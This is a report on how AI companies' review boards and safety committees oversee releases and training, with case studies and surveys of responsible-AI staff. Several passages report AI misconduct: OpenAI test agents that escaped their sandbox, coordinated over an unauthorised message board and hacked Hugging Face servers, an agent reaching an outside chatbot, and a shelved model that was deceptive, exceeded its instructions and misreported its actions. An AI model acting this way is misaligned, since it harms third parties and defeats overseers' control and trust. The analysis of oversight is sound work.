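OpenAI's description is less clear about who conducts these reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" means that a model could reach employees without the group reviewing it. The 2025 framework covers some internal deployments, as described above, but a less striking model might not qualify.

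When employees disagree about whether to disclose a safety incident, the advisory group decides, but it can only recommend whether to release the model that caused the incident.

OpenAI can also stop work while a model is still in training. A system called Control Room cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that speed helps only if someone on duty has the authority to use the system and knows when to do so. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

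The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused about two weeks of training in August and put its largest run on hold, around the time of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. These expensive pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop training, but they are not evidence that a review board could make it stop when the chief executive wanted to continue.

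### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the best claim to the power to stop an AI system. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the new name of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which has a public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to both.

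Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the committee oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even when the model is below the thresholds in the company's own rules. It can therefore stop the release of a model that the advisory group and the chief executive have both approved. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the agreements, mentions only a right to review decisions and demand information, and leaves any reversal to the full board.

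According to Not For Private Gain, the California agreement adds a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. This right could be very strong, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. The committee could refuse to let a large training run begin if "safety and security" includes that decision, but the right adds little to the power to halt releases if it covers only a short list of release decisions.

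OpenAI named four members to the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer. Kolter was still chair two years later, though the other members may have changed.

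Kolter's position is unusual because he sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. As of September 2026, every other nonprofit director sat on both, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the other committee members helped govern the business whose releases they might have to stop. They have a legal reason to resist commercial pressure, since the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. But directors who also work on sales targets will find it hard to set them aside when they make those decisions.

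Because of this problem, the agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. By September it had not designated one. It had appointed two new directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

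The committee's staffing looks weaker than its legal powers. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the agreement for this support is private. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee may still have help that isn't public, possibly from employees borrowed from the company. Those employees would know the models well, but they would later return to the managers whose decisions they had questioned.

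The committee has used its authority, at least to ask for delays, as Kolter has testified. Outsiders know little about how often it prevails in disagreements.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

These powers took time to develop. In an early comparison of the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, METR found that all three companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by directors or outsiders. They have since taken different approaches.

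Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the decision on whether to deploy a model. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, likewise describes Anthropic as escalating high-risk cases to both bodies. The policy gave the directors and the Trust no vote on the release, but it improved on OpenAI's written procedure in one respect, because they learned of the decision while they could still object.

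The trust's main power is that it can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. A chief executive who expects the trust to care about safety has a reason to be careful long before any dispute. In a dispute, though, the trust would have to work through the board, and a system could launch before the board acted.

Google DeepMind relied on councils instead. When a model reached an alert threshold, meaning that tests suggested it was getting close to a dangerous capability, a governance body had to review and approve the company's response plan. The policy, as quoted in the 2025 comparison, listed DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as possible bodies. On paper, the power to approve plans gave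 these councils more authority than OpenAI's advisory group, which made recommendations. But the policy introduced the list with "such as" and joined its items with "and/or", so it did not commit the company to using any particular council. Approving a response plan also did not necessarily mean approving the model's release.

Both companies have rewritten their policies since then, and these lines of authority may have changed. Anthropic's new policy adds outside review of some risk reports, which improves the evidence but does not by itself give anyone a veto. Google DeepMind's lines of authority still seem unclear, since the Future of Life Institute could not tell in 2026 which body could halt a release independently of the executives. Of the three companies, OpenAI has the clearest public record of a body that can overrule the chief executive on a release, partly because two states negotiated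 for it.

### Which powers are strongest?

A body that reviews AI systems can hold five kinds of power, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The body comments, and leaders may go ahead without it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Right to be consulted | Leaders must bring the matter to the body before they act | Anthropic's directors and trust, under the 2025 policy |
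| Veto | The project goes ahead unless the body objects | The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt releases |
| Approval | The project waits until the body agrees | Google DeepMind's councils, for response plans in 2025 |
| Removal | The body can replace the people in charge | OpenAI's nonprofit, over the company's directors |

A right of approval can be a stronger check than a veto, though people often assume the opposite. The two differ in what happens when a committee does nothing. If a committee with a veto never hears about a launch, the launch goes ahead. If the launch needs the committee's approval, managers have to tell the committee about it, and a committee that wants more evidence can wait. Requiring approval therefore solves part of the problem of committees not hearing about launches, but it also makes the committee a bottleneck, which can delay an urgent security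 fix.

The power to remove managers is the strongest in the long run, because it affects every decision made by managers who want to keep their jobs. But it is a poor way to stop a particular model, because replacing a chief executive is slow and disruptive, and directors will hesitate to do it over one disputed test result. OpenAI's nonprofit board can remove the company's directors, but it would mostly be removing its own members, because the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people.

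An advisory body is still useful if someone with more power listens to it. OpenAI's advisory group can examine details that part-time directors would miss, and the Safety and Security Committee can act on a warning that the chief executive rejected, so the two could work better together than either would alone. This requires the group's warnings to reach the committee directly. The framework gives the committee the right to demand reports, but it does not require anyone to inform the committee of each disagreement.

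### Do these powers reach training and internal use?

How early a review body can step in matters as much as how strong its powers are. A body that can stop only public releases cannot prevent a model from causing harm before its release, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's framework, when safeguards must be in place depends on the danger. For a model at the High level for biological weapons, protections against misuse must be ready before public release, while security controls to stop theft apply earlier. At the High level for cyber attacks, OpenAI must also protect against a misaligned model before its own staff use it on a large scale. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to sell the model. This is a sensible way to match effort to risk, but the company has to recognise the risk early enough. If a model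 crosses the Critical threshold halfway through training, the strictest rules apply only once somebody has tested it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to released models.

The Safety and Security Committee's power over training is less certain. The Delaware Department of Justice describes oversight of "model development and deployment", which plainly includes training, but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. The committee might reasonably read its power to require "mitigation measures" as including an order to pause a training run. OpenAI's leaders might disagree, and it would be better to settle what the unpublished contract means before a training run than during one.

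In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved at least some of its reviews earlier by extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a model could have large effects inside the company even if no customer ever saw it.

### Why a veto on paper can fail

A veto over every stage is useful only if the people who hold it know when to use it. Even with a complete veto over Heron, Calder's directors might not have used it until March, four months after the launch, because their auditors didn't read the minutes until then.

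OpenAI's agreements try to prevent this. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly get, along with anything extra they receive about safety and security. These are good rights, but they cover only information that reaches the directors. If managers do not think a problem is worth reporting to the board, Kolter will not hear about it either. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told his committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face incident. A rule that certain events must be reported to the committee within a day would be more reliable than a general right to see board papers.

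A committee also needs people who can interpret the information it receives. A Capabilities Report may show that a model failed a test, but members need to know whether the test was hard, whether the team tried it often enough and what a better test would have found. Four part-time directors can ask these questions but cannot rerun the tests, so they depend on the company's safety staff, whose own position may be changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, directors without their own staff have no independent way to make up for a loss of expertise among the company's safety staff.

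Finally, reviewers have to be able to object without losing their positions. The Safety and Security Committee has some protection because OpenAI has promised Delaware that the committee will stay within the nonprofit and that the attorney general will get advance notice of significant changes in governance. Closing it quietly, as Twitter did with much of its ethics team, would break a commitment to a state official. The Safety Advisory Group has no similar protection. Every member's term runs out within a year, so a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can let terms expire instead of dismissing anyone.

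## What have review boards done when a decision was contested?

A company can close a review board long before its members' terms run out. In spring 2019, Google closed its external advisory panel on AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, about a week after announcing it.

The dispute was over two of the panel's members: Kay Coles James, president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment. Google ended the whole panel instead of replacing individual members. The panel never received a decision about an AI system to review, so the case is weak evidence about review, though better evidence of how easily a company can drop a panel that exists only at its invitation.

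### Meta and Axon

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts and accounts. In 2021 Facebook, as the company was then called, asked the board to review the indefinite suspension it had imposed on Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose another penalty. Within a month, Facebook set the suspension at two years. Facebook had declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, so the board had to rule on an incomplete record despite its binding power.

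Axon's panel had no such power. Axon makes Tasers, which stun people with an electric shock, and its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had been advising it for three years when the two fell out in June 2022. A few weeks earlier, most of the panel's members had voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the panel, that it would develop such drones for schools.

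Nine of the eleven members of Axon's panel resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, but it was also facing loud public criticism, so the resignations may not have been decisive. They did effectively end the panel. Members can resign in protest only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to listen to them.

### Did Microsoft bypass the joint safety board?

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a more formal check in 2021, the joint Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in further products. Microsoft said the companies had already used the process for several frontier models.

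Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in court in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers called Campbell as a witness, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

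Microsoft's general account and Campbell's testimony can both be true, because a company can send most of its models to a review board and still launch one early in a single country. Campbell was testifying for the side suing OpenAI, but she is somewhat more credible because she conceded to the company's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI.

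If she is right, the board's weakness was that it depended on the companies to submit their models. Campbell's argument about precedents also seems right, because a habit of skipping reviews for low-risk products makes it easier to skip them for dangerous ones.

### What happened when OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive

OpenAI's directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, a former director, testified at the trial that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

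In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to remove Altman. Toner testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single event. After an outcry among employees and the public, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and much of the staff wanted him back. No company charter mentions this limit on the power of removal. Directors who plan to use that power in a safety dispute need to be able to explain their decision to employees quickly, which is difficult if managers have kept the directors poorly informed. The case offers little evidence about how a release review would go, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

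### Two delays at OpenAI

The best evidence that a review body can slow down a release comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also held up the model. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

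The committee can order OpenAI to halt a release, but in these cases it apparently only had to ask. A request for data can also delay a launch informally, but only if managers are waiting for the committee to finish. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated the committee's review as something close to a right of approval, at least for some models.

The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. Not For Private Gain notes that details of when and why the committee used its authority are missing. The delays could have lasted a weekend or three months, and OpenAI might have used that time to fix a serious flaw or just to finish some paperwork. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's performance.

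### Who saw the warnings before the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

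| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The information did not reach the leaders of the later response |
| June 27 | An alert, which responders traced to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, closed known gaps and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
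| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents regained internet access on July 8, one day after the tests resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The company disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

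The on-call staff's decision on June 27 to let the test continue is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew that the agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI has not published their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

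Mowshowitz also argues that the team that saw the message board in late May decided not to halt the work or pass the information up the chain. OpenAI's account confirms that a team saw the activity and that the leaders of the July response did not understand its significance, but it does not establish that anyone deliberately kept the information from them. The team may not have realised what it was looking at. If so, a rule to report anything serious would not have helped much, and a rule that named specific events, such as any unauthorised internet access, would have worked better.

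In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. This probably made things worse, because security staff naturally look for the hole that an intruder used. They closed several in early July. Someone reviewing the models' behaviour would have asked why the models kept looking for holes, and might have refused to restart the tests without an answer.

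### Where were OpenAI's review boards?

No public information suggests that a review board took part in any decision before the break-in. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw the later investigation, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

The Safety Advisory Group may have had no reason to review the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Reviews normally start when a deployment is planned, except that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the models were at that level on a plain reading of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical,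 so it evidently had not given the research prototype that rating.

OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have helped, but the June 27 alert had already reached people who could have acted on it, and they let the test continue.

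Outside investigators have not filled the gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This covered the agents' most dramatic behaviour but excluded the events that would reveal most about OpenAI's management, which were the late May sightings, the June 27 decision and the first response on July 5. The company is still reviewing its own response processes.

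OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Under a rule it published on August 26, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When the agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to respond. If that alert counted as one of the most severe, the responders missed the new deadline by about two hours.

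Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, as Axios reports, and California later sued the company over it. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, but state officials imposed them, not a review board.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes both companies' incidents to an outside vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests. It considers OpenAI's incident more serious, partly because so many agents coordinated their work.

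Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the only one of these incidents that a company discovered early. OpenAI had information and failed to act on it, while Anthropic and Meta apparently had nothing to escalate until later. A review board could have helped at OpenAI if someone had called it in. At Anthropic and Meta, it would have needed to check the test environments before anyone suspected a problem.

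Neither Axios nor Not For Private Gain mentions a review body in its account of the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Anthropic's trust and Meta's managers may have discussed the incidents, but outsiders cannot compare how the three companies' boards performed.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

Soon after the break-in, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that this meant disbanding the preparedness team, but OpenAI denies it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

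The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but it is still disputed whether specialists who share a boss make up a team.

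Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain may have it, but she also has a large department to run. Splitting up the work has some advantages, since a cyber specialist who sits with other cyber specialists may notice a new capability sooner. But each group may set its own standard of evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group would then have to compare reports based on different standards.

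OpenAI had given a similar explanation for earlier changes. At the trial in May, Kolter named the preparedness team as one of several safety groups. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research of two teams OpenAI had dissolved, which had worked on controlling very capable AI and on preparing for it (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His statement doesn't establish how much of that work stopped. It is also unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any say in the July change.

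### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was too deceptive and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

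This is the clearest public case of an AI company giving up a nearly finished product because of its own safety tests. The model was weeks from launch, and OpenAI had described the Astra line as state of the art in software engineering and science. The case shows that internal review can stop a release.

It is much less clear that a review board deserves the credit. The public explanations came from Jain, who is a manager. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier release, so the Safety Advisory Group was due to review the model and may have recommended against launching it. The Safety and Security Committee may have asked for one of the delays. Or Jain and Altman may have decided before either body met. The framework's danger thresholds concern weapons, cyber attacks and AI research, so deception alone would not have forced the decision. OpenAI appears to have applied a broader standard than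 its written one, which is encouraging, although a company can relax an unwritten standard without telling anyone.

The timing also made caution easier. Two months after the Hugging Face incident, several state attorneys general were scrutinising OpenAI, and another model that ignored its instructions would have been very damaging. OpenAI also had a successor on the way, and by November it was rating GPT-6.2 Astra. A harder test would be a model with the same faults at a time when the company was under little scrutiny, a rival was about to launch, and no replacement was ready.

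### An appeal from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, a dispute about staff reached OpenAI's review bodies. The week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

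The three maintain that they followed the company's norms when working with outsiders, and that unclear rules were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of an employment dispute. They did not ask for their jobs back. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, to protect its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

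None of the three bodies has obvious power over dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could argue that researchers' freedom to report problems is a safety matter, but its contract with the company is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether that argument would succeed. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessments inside the company. This at least partly met one of the requests. Altman had promised such assessments on September 12, before the dismissals, so neither the letter nor the review bodies deserve much credit for them.

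### How much can these cases prove?

The way each case became public affects what anyone can learn from it.

| Case | How outsiders learned about it |
|---|---|
| Axon's Taser drones | Axon announced the plan, and panel members resigned in public |
| GPT-4 in India | A former employee described it |
| Two delayed releases at OpenAI | Kolter testified in a lawsuit |
| Hugging Face incident | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
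| Preparedness team | A newspaper reported the change, and OpenAI disputed the report |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper reported the decision, and OpenAI confirmed it |

None of these accounts began with a review board publishing its own decisions. Kolter might never have mentioned the two delays if Musk had not sued OpenAI. Successes are especially easy to miss because a committee that persuades a chief executive to wait another month has nothing to gain from announcing it, and managers might stop confiding in a committee that did. Some failures also go unnoticed, because a board can approve a dangerous model and never find out that it was dangerous if nobody misuses it.

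The record is also mostly about OpenAI, which has gone through a trial, made agreements with two states and drawn constant attention from journalists. This imbalance does not show that its boards are worse than those at Google or Microsoft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and private information to the METR report. It is unknown how many of the 44 incidents reached a review board.

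Kolter's committee at OpenAI has obtained delays, and on-call staff have let a test continue that a board might have stopped, but these few cases cannot establish how often either happens. If the committee had reviewed 4 releases, two formal delays would mean that it objected to half of them, compared with 5% if it had reviewed 40. OpenAI could publish the number of releases reviewed without revealing anything about a particular model.

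## What do people who work under these reviews report?

Most reviews never lead to a lawsuit, a resignation or a news story, so researchers have tried to learn about them by asking staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's own practices fall within the subject.

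### What 161 studies found

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that studied people working on AI in industry. All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified, so they were partly summarising their own work.

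Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two used controlled experiments. The research is therefore good evidence of what staff think of their workplaces, but it is weak evidence on whether review changed the products.

Staff report progress. In studies from before about 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some discovered biases in their models by accident. Later studies describe specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and cross-functional oversight boards. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Most of the evidence for progress comes from comparing different groups of people, but the researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had started taking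 AI ethics more seriously.

The complaints have changed less. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and a similar number found that even the staff assigned to it often lacked the expertise. More than 100 describe policies and tools as too abstract to use. A complaint in 120 papers is probably common, but that doesn't mean it is true of three-quarters of companies, especially since researchers who ask about obstacles tend to hear about them.

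The review has two large gaps. Only 9 papers included participants from Asia. (The review gives conflicting figures for American participation, about 80% in one place and 38% in another.) Most of the studies also concern older, predictive kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The findings below come mainly from more ordinary companies. Frontier developers may well face similar pressures, but these studies cannot confirm it.

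### Eight review boards described by people who use them

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who built, used or evaluated AI. Eight of them worked at organisations with a review board.

| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems, depending on risk | No power to decide |
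| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Systems that developers bring to it | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, more closely where risk is higher | Consensus |

Five of the eight boards could stop a system. The only technology company with a board had not given it that power. This is a single case, but it fits interviewees' reports that banks and health organisations already had a culture of regulation and could add AI to existing procedures. Ten of the 17 interviewees named this kind of integration as a condition of success, more than named any other.

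Review could be quick or very slow. At one financial firm, approval was almost instant for a low-risk model and took between two weeks and a month for a complex one. At one health organisation, approval could take more than a year for a tool that worked within patients' electronic records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Thirteen interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said colleagues saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

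Four organisations gave one person the power to approve algorithms, and three of them also had a board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of a single decision-maker, but worried about narrow knowledge, conflicts of interest and what would happen when that person left. They generally preferred a committee. Their concerns are a reasonable objection to relying on a chief risk officer alone, though a company can have a committee examine a system and still hold one executive responsible for the decision.

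Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their interviewees struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and nobody could say what a good number would be. The conclusion is therefore based on the opinions of people the researchers chose because they were likely to take part in this work.

### Late reviews and launch dates

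Reviewers often see a system only when it is almost finished. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams often consulted these staff only after training a model and shortly before launching it. If the training data is unsuitable, fixing it at that stage means collecting new data and training the model again, so the team has a strong reason to settle for a smaller change.

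Ethics staff who joined a project while it was still an idea had better experiences, because the team could change direction easily. One interviewee, called Gabriel in the study, thought early involvement would remove most of the anger teams felt towards reviewers. This is a problem for policies like OpenAI's framework, which start most reviews when the company plans a deployment.

Launch dates make late review worse. According to Ali and colleagues, leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for each project. Teams were usually friendly to ethics staff but resisted recommendations that threatened the date, and could do so even when they agreed about the harm.

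Ethics staff and engineers tend to see product managers as the people who decide, but many product managers disagree. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers generally described themselves as upholding rules that came from above. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tools he used. An engineer can therefore leave a concern to the product manager, who leaves it to a compliance team, even though that team may never hear about it.

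One manager also said that promotions and rewards were closely tied to shipping products, so stopping a launch without showing the team how to proceed would be "a disaster". In the survey, though, only 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility meant. Clearer rules might therefore help more people than new bonuses would. However, the survey may understate the role of incentives, because people admit to confusion more easily than to putting a promotion first.

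### Reviewers who depend on goodwill

Most of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues could not order anyone to change a product, so they relied on persuasion. "Dave" found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting his results. "Kate" rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead. "Ayesha" needed engineers' help but had to avoid asking too often.

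These tactics can work, and a team that understands a problem may fix it more thoroughly than one that is obeying an order. But a reviewer who needs the same team's cooperation next month has a reason to hold back some objections. Results also varied widely between teams. Some ethics staff stopped dealing with uninterested teams, so the teams that most needed review could get the least.

Reorganisations disrupt the relationships that reviewers rely on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. A reviewer whose influence depends on knowing the right manager has to start again when that manager moves. OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness staff in July 2026 may have disrupted relationships in a similar way, even if nobody lost a job.

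Informal influence also leaves few records. Suppose Kate persuades a team to replace a bad dataset in the first week. The final review will find no problem, and nobody will write down that she prevented one. If a manager talks her out of a valid concern over lunch, the final review may look the same. An outsider who counts a board's rejections therefore cannot tell whether its members rarely need to object or are afraid to.

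One person whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired because their work did not show up in measures of code or efficiency.

### Forms completed for their own sake

Staff can complete the paperwork for a written review process without thinking about the system, though such a process should solve some of these problems. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation and interviewed five of its staff for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. The organisation's governance team provided templates, offered training and coached data scientists individually.

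Few of the data scientists took much interest in responsible AI. It came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the researchers attended. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team filled them in afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none.

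If a team fills in a template after making its decisions, a reviewer may think that the template guided the design. The researchers suspect that news coverage led staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so that those whose projects involved neither overlooked privacy or safety risks. They studied only one organisation and could not record its meetings, but Deng and colleagues found the same worry about box-ticking in many other studies.

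Staff take more interest in requirements that help them do their jobs. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop with three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner from an AI startup. The participants placed 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act on a chart by impact and effort.

They liked the requirement to log what the system did, because logs would also help them trace errors that customers reported. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management poorly, because they thought these mainly served auditors. They called the documentation's value beyond compliance "negligible". The startup already held ISO 42001 certification, yet one action from the workshop was to tell the team about the risk management process that the certification covered.

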